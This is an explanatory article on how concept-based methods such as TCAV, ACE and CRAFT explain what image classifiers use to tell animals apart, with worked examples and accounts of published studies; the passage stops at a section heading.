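# Explaining how image classifiers tell animals apart through visual concepts

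## What it means to explain a classifier by visual concepts

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and scores each category on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. A training program adjusts the numbers in those layers on many labelled photographs until the right category tends to score highest. Nobody writes down the rules that separate one category from another. Researchers in concept-based explanation, a branch of machine learning, try to recover such rules in terms people already use for what they see, such as stripes, ear shape, or a pale fringe on a wing. Most want to find faults in classifiers, though some also hope to learn about the animals.

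Anyone with the file for a classifier that separates cats from dogs can inspect its arithmetic, but a vet couldn't learn from the numbers how it tells the animals apart. Its accuracy shows that it relies on something that works for the test photographs, but not what that is. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) illustrates a more useful kind of explanation: if the pupils in a particular photograph were larger, the probability of "cat" would fall by 10%. This names a property and gives the direction and size of its effect, and anyone who can edit the pupils and run the classifier again can check it.

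### From pixels to a category

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so an image 224 pixels square is a list of 150,528 numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the one it receives, and the numbers in this new list are the image's activations at that layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats an image's activations at a layer that computes *m* numbers as a point in a space of *m* dimensions. In *Concept-based explanations*, Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) teach their students the conventional account, in which early layers respond to edges, later ones to parts and the highest ones to whole objects.

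It helps to cut the network in two at one of these layers. The part before the cut, the encoder, turns the image into activations *z*. The part after it, the head, turns *z* into a category. In many networks the head that follows the last hidden layer is a single linear step. For each category it multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

logit(cat) = *w*(cat) · *z* + *b*(cat)

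The result is the category's logit, its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. With two categories, the probability of "cat" depends only on the gap between the logits and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

A direction in activation space specifies the proportions in which to change the activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations and a photograph produced the point (3, 1). One step along the direction (0.6, 0.8) leads to (3.6, 1.8). If the cat weights minus the dog weights are (1, 2), and the constants cancel, that step widens the gap between the logits from 5 to 7.2. If the difference in weights is (4, −3) instead, the gap is 9 both before and after the step. In that case the activations still vary along the direction from one photograph to the next, but this variation doesn't affect the head's choice between cat and dog. Much of the difficulty in this field arises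 because finding a property inside a network does not establish that the decision depends on it.

The same numbers show why researchers prefer to measure effects on logits. A substantial push along the direction that raises the logit gap from 5 to 7.2 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%.

Many methods assume that a network represents a recognisable property, such as "striped", as a direction in its activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use it to measure the strength of a concept in an image as the cosine of the angle between the image's activations and the concept's direction. The strength is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative when the angle is larger.

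### What a heatmap can show

The most common visual explanation is the heatmap, which predates concept-based explanations. It marks the regions of an image that most affected a decision, but doesn't identify concepts. One way to make a heatmap is to compute how quickly the logit changes as each pixel's value changes. LIME, a method from 2016, works with segments of the image instead. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of segments covered, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the category's probability from which segments remained visible, and marks the segments with the largest coefficients.

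On the cat photograph, such a map might highlight the eyes, so the classifier is probably not relying on the sofa. But the map doesn't show whether the classifier is using the size of the pupil, the colour of the iris or the shape of the lids. Lang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for lions and cheetahs, where heatmaps handle eye size badly because size has no location of its own. They add that a heatmap can show which area to change to alter the decision, but not how to change it.

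In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A reader who saw only the husky map would find it convincing, and Rudin objects to publishing maps for the correct category alone. Each heatmap also covers only one picture. Kim and colleagues point out that if the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, someone has to look through the maps and form an impression of how important ears are to the category "cat". They also cite work in which networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, which casts doubt on the maps as explanations of what training achieved.

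*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, describes the gap between where a model "looks" and what it "sees". The distinction is sound, though the verbs are metaphors, and location is still useful when it is paired with a property. *ConEx*, by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), draws a separate heatmap for each concept, showing where the concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

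### Concept, feature and trait

Three words are easy to run together here, and the cat's pupils can keep them apart.

A concept is a visual property that recurs across images and serves as a unit of explanation, such as "large pupils", "drooping ears" or "open mouth". These properties can be at very different levels. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), for example, counts wearing a hat, being a taxi and being yellow as concepts. A property qualifies if people can recognise it from one picture to the next.

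A feature is one direction or coordinate inside the model, and it may or may not match a concept. Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as translating between the machine's numbers and human concepts, and they accept that the translation will miss things on both sides. One reason is that a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things. Another is that networks appear to represent more features than they have units, by packing them into overlapping directions. A large set of directions can separate some of these features, but Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that even when the set is sparse and nearly at right angles, some directions may mean nothing to a person. They found that established measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another, or with a score that they had validated in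 a user study. Directions may also be a simplification. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINOv2, proposes that concepts are better described as bounded regions of the space than as unbounded directions. The linear hypothesis, that concepts correspond to directions, is therefore best treated as a working assumption and judged case by case by testing the directions it yields.

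A trait is a property of the animal that someone could observe or measure without a classifier. A diagnostic trait separates one species or subspecies from another. Butterflies of the genus *Heliconius* provide good examples, because natural selection has made different species look almost identical. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of mimics that specialists distinguish by details such as the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing rays and the placement of a red patch on the forewing.

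Pupil size in a photograph is a less useful trait. A cat's pupils widen in dim light, so whether the concept "large pupils" applies depends on the lighting as well as the animal. Even if the classifier had a feature that closely tracked pupil size and relied on it heavily, pupil size would still be a bad way to tell a cat from a dog.

### Three questions that a single explanation can confuse

"What distinguishes these two animals?" can mean at least three things: which properties the model uses, which properties separate the photographs in the dataset (whether or not any model uses them), or which properties separate the animals in nature. Each requires different evidence. To learn what the model uses, a researcher has to alter a property, in the image or in the activations, and observe how the logits change. To learn what separates the photographs, it is enough to count how often each property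 appears with each animal. Learning what separates the animals in nature requires specimens and people who know the animals, which no experiment on the classifier can replace. Lang and colleagues state explicitly that their method explains what a classifier has learned, not the true label.

The best-known case in which the answers differ is a classifier for wolves and huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice, although the story is often retold as an accident.

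In this case all three answers are known. The model used snow. Snow separated the training photographs perfectly because the researchers had arranged for it to. In nature, snow is not a property of either animal. Many of the pictures presumably also showed the physical features that distinguish a wolf from a husky, but the classifier could fit its 20 examples without them.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course took part in the experiment. They first saw ten predictions, all correct except those for a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. They then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large for such a small group, although some of it may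 come from seeing the same pictures a second time.

The result is also easier to show with a heatmap than most animal problems would be, because the snow lies in the background, away from the animal. A map of where the classifier found its evidence therefore nearly shows what that evidence was. Had the classifier relied on the width of the muzzle or the colour of the eyes, the map would have marked the face without showing the students which feature mattered. Even snow can be hard to test, because LIME covers a segment with the segment's own average colour, which leaves a patch of snow white. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, point out that a segment of nearly uniform colour may be impossible to hide in this way. Their demonstration used a standard network, Inception v3, rather than the faulty classifier. With all but one segment of a dog photograph covered in average colours, the network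 still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, against 83% for the untouched image. When the covering was solid black, its top predictions became Siberian husky and chihuahua.

Classifiers can also rely on backgrounds that nobody planted in the data. Canizales and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of concepts that preserved a prediction when they erased the other concepts on their list from the activations. For some correctly classified photographs of deer, the set was "forest" alone. This does not show that the classifier used only the forest, because erasing one concept can disturb others, and the activations may hold information that no concept on the list covers. The case is more ordinary than that of the wolves, since deer do live in forests. The background is therefore a fair clue in the wild as well as in the dataset, and a classifier that uses it will often be right. But it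 only indicates where deer tend to be, so it would not help the classifier recognise a deer in a car park.

### The photographs behind the research

What separates the photographs depends on who collected them and how, and three datasets recur in work on animals.

In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowd workers marked 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as belly colours, on each image, and some of the labels are wrong. Even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some of the species apart. Caltech warns that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, a large general collection on which many networks train first, so a network may have already trained on some of the photographs used to test it.

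Animals with Attributes has two versions, with the same 50 kinds of animal and the same 85 attributes. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced the second version, which has 37,322 images, compared with 30,475 in the original. *VL-Taboo* (2022) notes that the attributes describe the class, not the individual image. A photograph that shows only an animal's head therefore still has the attribute "tail" if the animal's class has it.

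*StarGAN v2* (2019) introduced AFHQ, a dataset of 15,000 close-up animal faces, with 5,000 each of cats, dogs and wild animals. The faces are aligned so that the eyes sit at the centre, which makes them easy to edit and compare. The alignment also largely removes tails, gait and body size from view, so an explanation of a classifier trained on AFHQ can only be about faces.

### Matching the method to the aim

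Chen and colleagues teach their students that explaining a classifier by concepts takes two steps, obtaining the concepts and relating the model's predictions to them. Methods differ in how they carry out each step and in how much they require of the user. A researcher who already suspects that the model relies on snow needs only some pictures of snow to test this, while one with no particular suspicion has to start from what the model contains.

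| Aim | Type of method | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Test a suspicion about one property | Concept activation vector: find the concept's direction and measure how the logit responds along it | Example images with the concept, and others for comparison |
| Get a list of the concepts in a model | Concept extraction, for instance by grouping image segments or training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features | Images, and someone to interpret the results |
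| Explain the decision on one image | Counterfactual image: edit one property and record the change in output | A generator that can make realistic edits |
| Build a classifier that people can read | Concept bottleneck model: predict concept scores, then the category from those scores alone | In the original design, concept labels for all the training images |
| Find traits nobody has named | Sparse autoencoder, with a ranking of its features by how well they separate two groups of animals | Images labelled by species or subspecies, and an expert to check the candidates |

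## Testing whether a concept you can name matters to the model

A user can test, without retraining the network, whether a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes. The standard method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced. The user supplies pictures of stripes, and TCAV finds a direction in activation space that leads towards those pictures. It then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the logit for "zebra".

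### From example pictures to a score

The user begins with two sets of images, one that shows the concept and one picked at random. For stripes, the first set can contain shirts, awnings or wallpaper, since the examples need not come from the classifier's own categories. Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures from a search engine were enough for some concepts.

The user then picks a layer and records the activations *f*(*x*) that each image *x* produces there. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by adjusting weights *v* and a constant *b* to make *v* · *f*(*x*) + *b* positive for the striped images and negative for the random ones. The points where this sum equals zero form a flat boundary, and *v* is perpendicular to it. Scaled to a length of 1, *v* is the concept activation vector.

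Up to this point the category "zebra" has played no part. It enters through the rest of the network, which turns activations *z* into a logit *h*(*z*) for "zebra". The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast that logit changes as each activation increases. The sensitivity of a photograph to the concept is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

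Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.8, −0.2), and the concept activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A step of length 0.1 along the vector would raise the zebra logit by about 0.032.

The last step repeats this calculation for many zebra photographs and counts the positive results:

TCAV score = (zebra images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all zebra images tested)

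If 83 of 100 photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.83. A score near 1 means that a step towards stripes would raise the logit for almost every zebra. A score near 0 means that it would raise the logit for almost none, and a score near 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction.

The formula uses the logit of a single category, but the model's choice between two animals depends on the difference between their logits. Someone who wants to know how the model tells them apart should therefore set *h* to that difference and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

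### Why the score needs a random comparison

A linear classifier will return a direction for any two sets of images, even random ones. A layer often has thousands of activations, and in a space that large, a flat boundary can nearly always separate a few dozen points from a few dozen others. The resulting direction may mean nothing and still score far from 0.5. This problem is most extreme in the last hidden layer of a network whose head is a single linear step. The gradient there is the same for every image, so almost any vector scores exactly 0 or exactly 1.

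Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with a new set of random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ consistently from 0.5. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), who checked with the developers, report in *Best of both worlds* that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of a second group of vectors, trained on random images alone. This is the better test because it shows what an arbitrary set of pictures would score on the same network. A score of 0.83 for stripes, for example, is well above 0.5 but means little if random vectors often reach 0.8.

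### Stripes and zebras

In the original zebra test, Kim and colleagues compared the concepts "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" in GoogLeNet and Inception v3, two widely used image classifiers. In one layer of GoogLeNet, some vectors gave "dotted" a high score for zebras, but these failed the significance test, and among the vectors that passed, "striped" consistently scored highest.

Agreement with common sense is weak evidence, since nobody knew independently what the networks used. To find out, the same researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested whether accuracy fell when they removed the captions. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions did better on uncaptioned pictures, and their scores for the image concept were correspondingly higher.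 Fifty crowd workers used heatmaps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more to a network, and they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Schrouff and colleagues tested whether concept scores help people predict when an image classifier will answer "zebra". They added a score for single photographs, which sums the concept's effect along a path from a neutral starting point, such as a blank white image, to the photograph. It estimates how much of the change in the model's output the concept accounts for. The 78 participants, all machine learning researchers or practitioners, judged for each of 40 images whether Inception's top prediction would be "zebra". Everyone received basic facts about the model and a few sample predictions. The 27 people who received nothing more were right 69% of the time. The 28 who also saw the average concept scores for the whole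 category were right 65% of the time, and the 23 who saw both the averages and the scores for each photograph were right 82% of the time.

The gain from the individual scores is large, but it came mostly from images that the model classified correctly. On the 11 images it got wrong, participants' accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. The scores may also have revealed some answers directly. For example, every concept scored zero for a donkey-zebra cross that the model rejected, so a participant could learn that all zeros meant "not zebra" without understanding why. Many of the 40 images were odd cases, for which category averages provide little additional information.

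### The choice of example pictures

A concept activation vector reflects whatever its example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort images of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of pictures affects concept vectors. For one classifier of 365 kinds of scene, they computed vectors for 32 concepts twice, once from the photograph collection ADE20k and once from another called Pascal. The vectors worked well within their own collections, averaging 92.0 and 88.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. But the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08 (the paper gives 0.078 in its text and 0.087 in a figure). That puts them roughly 85 degrees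 apart, almost as far as two unrelated directions.

They suspect that the collections' different make-up is the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. A simpler method, which fits the model's predictions to the labelled concepts, gave "dog" as a leading reason for the prediction "corn field" when they used Pascal, but not when they used ADE20k. They recommend example pictures that resemble the classifier's training data. For a wildlife classifier, that would favour photographs of striped animals over wallpaper, though the vector might then also pick up legs and grass. When the concept is a suspected confounder, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests limiting this problem by drawing the images with and without the concept from the same category, so that the other differences tend to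 cancel.

The choice of random images also makes the results vary. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off, because some photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can switch its sign, however many random images are used. They recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the results to get a steady score. If the vector itself needs to be steady, they recommend using all the images in one run and replacing the trained classifier with the difference between the average activations of the concept images and the random images. Taking the difference is also much faster than training a classifier, and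 the 2026 reproducibility study cites experiments in which a vector of this type followed a confounder more closely than a linear classifier's did when the data were noisy.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to split the images. They trace the instability to the yes-or-no count and replace it with a graded one. For each photograph, they divide the sensitivity by its standard deviation, which they estimate from the spread of the example activations, and convert the result *t* into Φ(*t*), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. A photograph with *t* = 0.1 then contributes 0.54 and one with *t* = −0.1 contributes 0.46, where the original score would count 1 and 0. Assuming that the vector's errors follow a normal distribution, they prove that one vector from all the images, with a suitably softened count, matches the average of the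 split runs and has no larger variance. They also tested the method on CUB, with ten attributes and ten species. Their theoretical case against splitting is convincing. But the graded count reflects confidence that the effect is positive, so a tiny positive effect measured precisely still contributes almost 1.

### Layers and positions

The user also has to choose which layer to test, and that choice can change the result. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained "striped" vectors at several layers of a ResNet-50, a common image network. At every layer they tested, the vector separated striped images from others with more than 96% accuracy. A user who looked only at the scores from one late layer would conclude that the model associates stripes with both "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers neither category appeared sensitive to stripes.

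They also proved that two vectors at different layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus one that repeats along the vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so a test at each layer in effect measures a different version of "striped". Still, across 16 concepts and six categories, the layers split evenly on the direction of the effect in only 2.1% of cases, although 14% showed substantial disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues advise making vectors for several layers instead of relying on one.

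A vector can also depend on position. If every example picture has its stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Mapping the size of the vector's entries across the image grid reveals this dependence. It could be useful for aligned photographs, such as the animal faces in AFHQ, because a position in the frame corresponds to a part of the face.

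### Concepts that occur together

Correlated concepts are a more serious problem, because a concept that the model ignores can score highly through its association with one that the model uses. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with computer-drawn shapes. In one version of their dataset, triangles could be any colour but no other shape was red. A network learned to detect striped triangles, and "red" scored highly along with "striped" and "triangle". Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. The vector for "red" had shifted towards the one for "triangle". In wildlife photographs, "savannah" could score highly in the same way through its association with "striped".

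A concept can also pass the test when no such correlation exists. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, with colours assigned independently of orientation, so colour was irrelevant to the task. The network classified every test image correctly, yet colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers. Colour was present in the activations, and because TCAV counts the signs of a concept's effects on the output and ignores their sizes, colour's slight effects produced a consistent score.

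In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) respond by scoring all the concepts together. Their method measures how much the activations at a layer vary from image to image and divides that variation among the supplied concepts and the category label. Where two concepts overlap, the shared part goes to the stronger one. They checked the method on a skin-cancer classifier whose training images never included the dark circular frame of a microscope lens. They added such frames to a varying share of the melanoma test images and to no other images. Concept activation vectors gave the frame substantial importance, though the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. The joint method gave it less than 1% in the last two layers, however closely frame and diagnosis coincided. Giving the shared part to the stronger concept is a convention, and it could hide a model's use of the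 weaker one. The method also describes what the activations contain but doesn't show how the decision would change if a concept changed. Even so, it handles the problem of coinciding concepts, which would most often mislead someone studying animals because animals' traits and habitats occur together.

### How large the effect is

Sensitivities of 0.001 and 5 count equally in a TCAV score. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could therefore score the same for "golf ball" even if one contributes far more. Their method, for convolutional networks, measures how much a concept contributes in a single photograph and shows where it appears.

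These networks store activations as a stack of grids, or feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. Visual-TCAV takes the difference between the average activations of the concept images and the random images, and averages it over all positions. This leaves one weight *p*(*i*) for each feature map *F*(*i*). The weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero, is the concept map:

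*M* = max(0, Σ *p*(*i*) *F*(*i*))

To measure how much a concept contributes to a category, Visual-TCAV raises the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradients of the category's logit along the way. This technique, called integrated gradients, divides the total change in the logit among the activations. Visual-TCAV keeps the positive shares, scales them, and adds up those that lie in feature maps associated with the concept and at places where the concept map is active. For a photograph of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. This result helps diagnose the error, which a score for the whole category could not do.

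De Santis and colleagues compared the two methods in a variant of the caption experiment. They put coloured letter tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training pictures of taxis, zebras and cucumbers, trained a network on each set, and tested all five on pictures with the wrong tags. The more tags a network had trained on, the more often the wrong tag misled it. The Visual-TCAV contributions of animals, objects and tags broadly followed this shift. TCAV gave high scores to both tags and contents in the networks trained with tags, so it did not show which mattered more. Kim and colleagues had reported a close match in their own experiment, but TCAV only counts how often a concept pushes the class score up, so it can track relative importance only when the less important concept also stops pushing the score in a consistent direction. Visual-TCAV's contributions for overlapping concepts,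 such as "car" and "wheel", cannot be added up to a total, and its developers have yet to adapt it to vision transformers, the other main type of image network.

### Which concepts, and how many

Even a well-measured concept can be a poor choice for an explanation. Explaining a bathroom by its toilet and shower assumes that the network recognises those objects first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear models to predict concepts from a general-purpose network's features. They scored each model by normalised average precision, which measures how well it ranks images with the concept above the rest, adjusted so that rare and common concepts can be compared. On the CUB bird dataset, the median score was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. Everyday objects also scored lower than scenes, though by a smaller margin (7.6% against 37.5%).

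If a network can barely detect a wing pattern, it probably doesn't identify the species by that pattern. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against the attributes, because the species scores came from a network trained to identify species, and errors in CUB's crowd-sourced labels limit any attribute model's score. The advice to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the category is sensible for explaining a model, but it would be a bad rule for choosing traits in a field guide, since a detail that is hard to see may be the one that distinguishes a species.

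Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 crowd workers to mark which concepts on a list were present in an image, and then to guess which of four categories the model had predicted. With 8 concepts, the workers found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. They guessed the model's prediction correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the list's length, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example images for each category.

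When workers were asked how long an explanation should be, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64, although they could see that longer lists reproduced the model's predictions more accurately. The paper takes 32 as the upper limit. The recognition results suggest a lower limit, since workers already missed more than a quarter of the concepts when the list had 8. Either limit is far below the 312 attributes in CUB.

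### Concepts that nobody thought to test

All these methods need someone to propose the concept. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues object in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that this takes effort and expertise and invites confirmation bias, because people test what they already believe. One response is to extract concepts automatically. The joint method of Rane and colleagues offers a partial safeguard by measuring how much of a layer's variation the supplied concepts leave unexplained. If that amount is large, the list may be missing something, but the method doesn't identify what.

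Most lists of candidate concepts would miss how one network identified zebras in the tagged pictures of De Santis and colleagues. The network was trained entirely on tagged images, and the obvious candidates for "zebra" were the animal and the letter Z on its tag. The Z had almost no influence. The network had learned to recognise the tags for taxis and cucumbers, and it labelled any picture without either tag "zebra".

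## Extracting the concepts a model has learned

Concept extraction starts from a model's activations, so nobody has to guess in advance what the model relies on. A program searches the activations that many images produce for recurring patterns. A person then looks at the images that show each pattern most strongly and decides what, if anything, the pattern represents.

### Clustering pieces of images

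ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) extracts concepts for one category at a time. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Inception v3 and 100 ImageNet categories, using 50 photographs of each. ACE cuts each photograph along boundaries of colour and texture three separate times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The larger pieces tend to hold whole objects, and the smaller ones patches of texture. ACE then resizes each piece to the network's input size, fills any empty space with grey and records the network's activations at a late layer.

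It then sorts the category's pieces into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations. It keeps the 40 pieces nearest each cluster's centre and drops clusters that come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept. Its pieces serve as the example pictures for a concept activation vector, and the cluster receives a TCAV score.

For police vans, the lettering on the side scored highly and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. The researchers then found jerseys in 48 of 50 training photographs of basketball.

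About 30 people tested whether the clusters made sense. Given six pieces, they found the one that did not belong 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. But when asked to describe a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

ACE can also return several clusters for what looks like one concept. It separated wavy, calm and shiny sea, and Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these differently. The grey filling can also affect the activations. Grobrügge and colleagues avoid most of this effect by passing a mask through the network along with the image, so later layers ignore activations from outside the piece.

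### Factorising the activations

In *CRAFT* (2023), Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ACE forces each piece into a single cluster, even if the piece shows several things. Their method treats each piece as a mixture of concepts. The user collects images that the model assigns to a category, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the model, not the labels. CRAFT enlarges crops from these images, so there is no blank space around them to fill.

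Suppose there are *n* crops and the chosen layer gives *p* activations for each. CRAFT stacks them in a table *A* with *n* rows and *p* columns. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so every entry in *A* is zero or positive. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to *A*:

*A* ≈ *U W*ᵀ

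Each of the *r* columns of *W* is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Each row of *U* lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Since *U* and *W* have no negative entries, concepts can only add to one another. To find out what a concept represents, the user looks at the crops with the highest values in its column of *U*. For a new image, CRAFT keeps *W* fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the image's activations.

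The factorisation is generally not unique. Suppose three crops have the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, and so do (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first crop contains two concepts under the first pair of directions but only one under the second. We cannot tell from the fit to the activations which description is closer to how the network works.

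CRAFT estimates importance by disturbing the concepts. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get an output *Y*. After many repetitions it computes the total Sobol index of each concept *i*:

*S*(*i*) = E[Var(*Y* | all multipliers except *i*'s)] / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when every other multiplier is held fixed. If *Y* were 3*M*(1) + *M*(2), the first concept would have an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Unlike a TCAV score, the index reflects the size of the effect and covers large changes as well as tiny steps. But a variance has no sign, so the index does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

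To locate a concept in an image, CRAFT applies an ordinary heatmap method to the concept's amount instead of the category's logit. This requires knowing how quickly the amount changes with each activation. The amount is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple formula, but the implicit function theorem gives this rate of change. Fel and colleagues used these maps on a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had labelled "shovel". They interpreted the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and "ski pants". Ski pants are common in pictures of people clearing snow.

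Late layers tend to merge the concepts of a category, because the network has to bring images of the same category together. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In an odd-one-out test with 37 laypeople, this second factorisation raised accuracy from 61% to 67%. The rise from 70% to 75% among 36 machine learning experts was not statistically significant.

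### When a list of concepts is complete

A list of important concepts can still leave out much of what the model needs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much it covers. They replace the activations at each position in the image with scores for their similarity to the concepts. A small network learns to rebuild the activations from these scores, and the original head classifies the result. The completeness of the list is

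*η* = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If chance is 50%, the model reaches 90% and the concept scores allow 82%, completeness is 32/40, or 0.8.

Dividing this total among the concepts is harder, because some matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of properties is present. Knowing all the properties but one is no better than guessing, so completeness stays at 0 until the last one joins the list. Their importance score, ConceptSHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It averages what a concept adds over every order in which someone could assemble the list *C* of *m* concepts:

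*s*(*i*) = Σ(*S* ⊆ *C* without *i*) [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*η*(*S* with *i*) − *η*(*S*)]

Suppose "ear shape" alone gives a completeness of 0.4, "fur pattern" alone gives 0.6, and both together give 0.9. Ear shape adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.35. Fur pattern scores 0.55 by the same calculation, and the two scores add up to 0.9.

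The same researchers extract concepts by searching for directions with high completeness, rewarding those that lie close to groups of real image patches and penalising those that resemble one another. In a test with drawn shapes, 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels. People who looked at the extracted examples identified all five, compared with an average of 3.0 from examples extracted by a version of ACE.

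They then applied the method to an Inception v3 network that was about 90% accurate at recognising the 50 kinds of animal in the Animals with Attributes dataset. The method produced 70 concepts, and removing near-duplicates left 53. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a range of settings. Since the method makes one list for all the animals, it can find concepts that several species share. One showed an oval head with large, round, black eyes, and was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another showed a more rectangular head, shared by bobcats, lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas. Grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

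The groups do not follow biological relationships, since antelopes and tigers are not closely related. The head shapes are therefore better understood as visual similarities that help the network than as traits of a natural group. High completeness shows that the scores carry enough information to recover the category, but the small network that rebuilds the activations may combine the scores in ways that the original model does not.

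Grobrügge and colleagues use a stricter form of accounting at the last hidden layer. They split the activations *z* into a part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Because the head is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

logit = *w* · *z*(1) + … + *w* · *z*(*m*) + *w* · *z*(remainder) + *b*

The remainder's share shows directly how much of the logit the concepts leave unexplained.

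### Concepts that favour one animal over another

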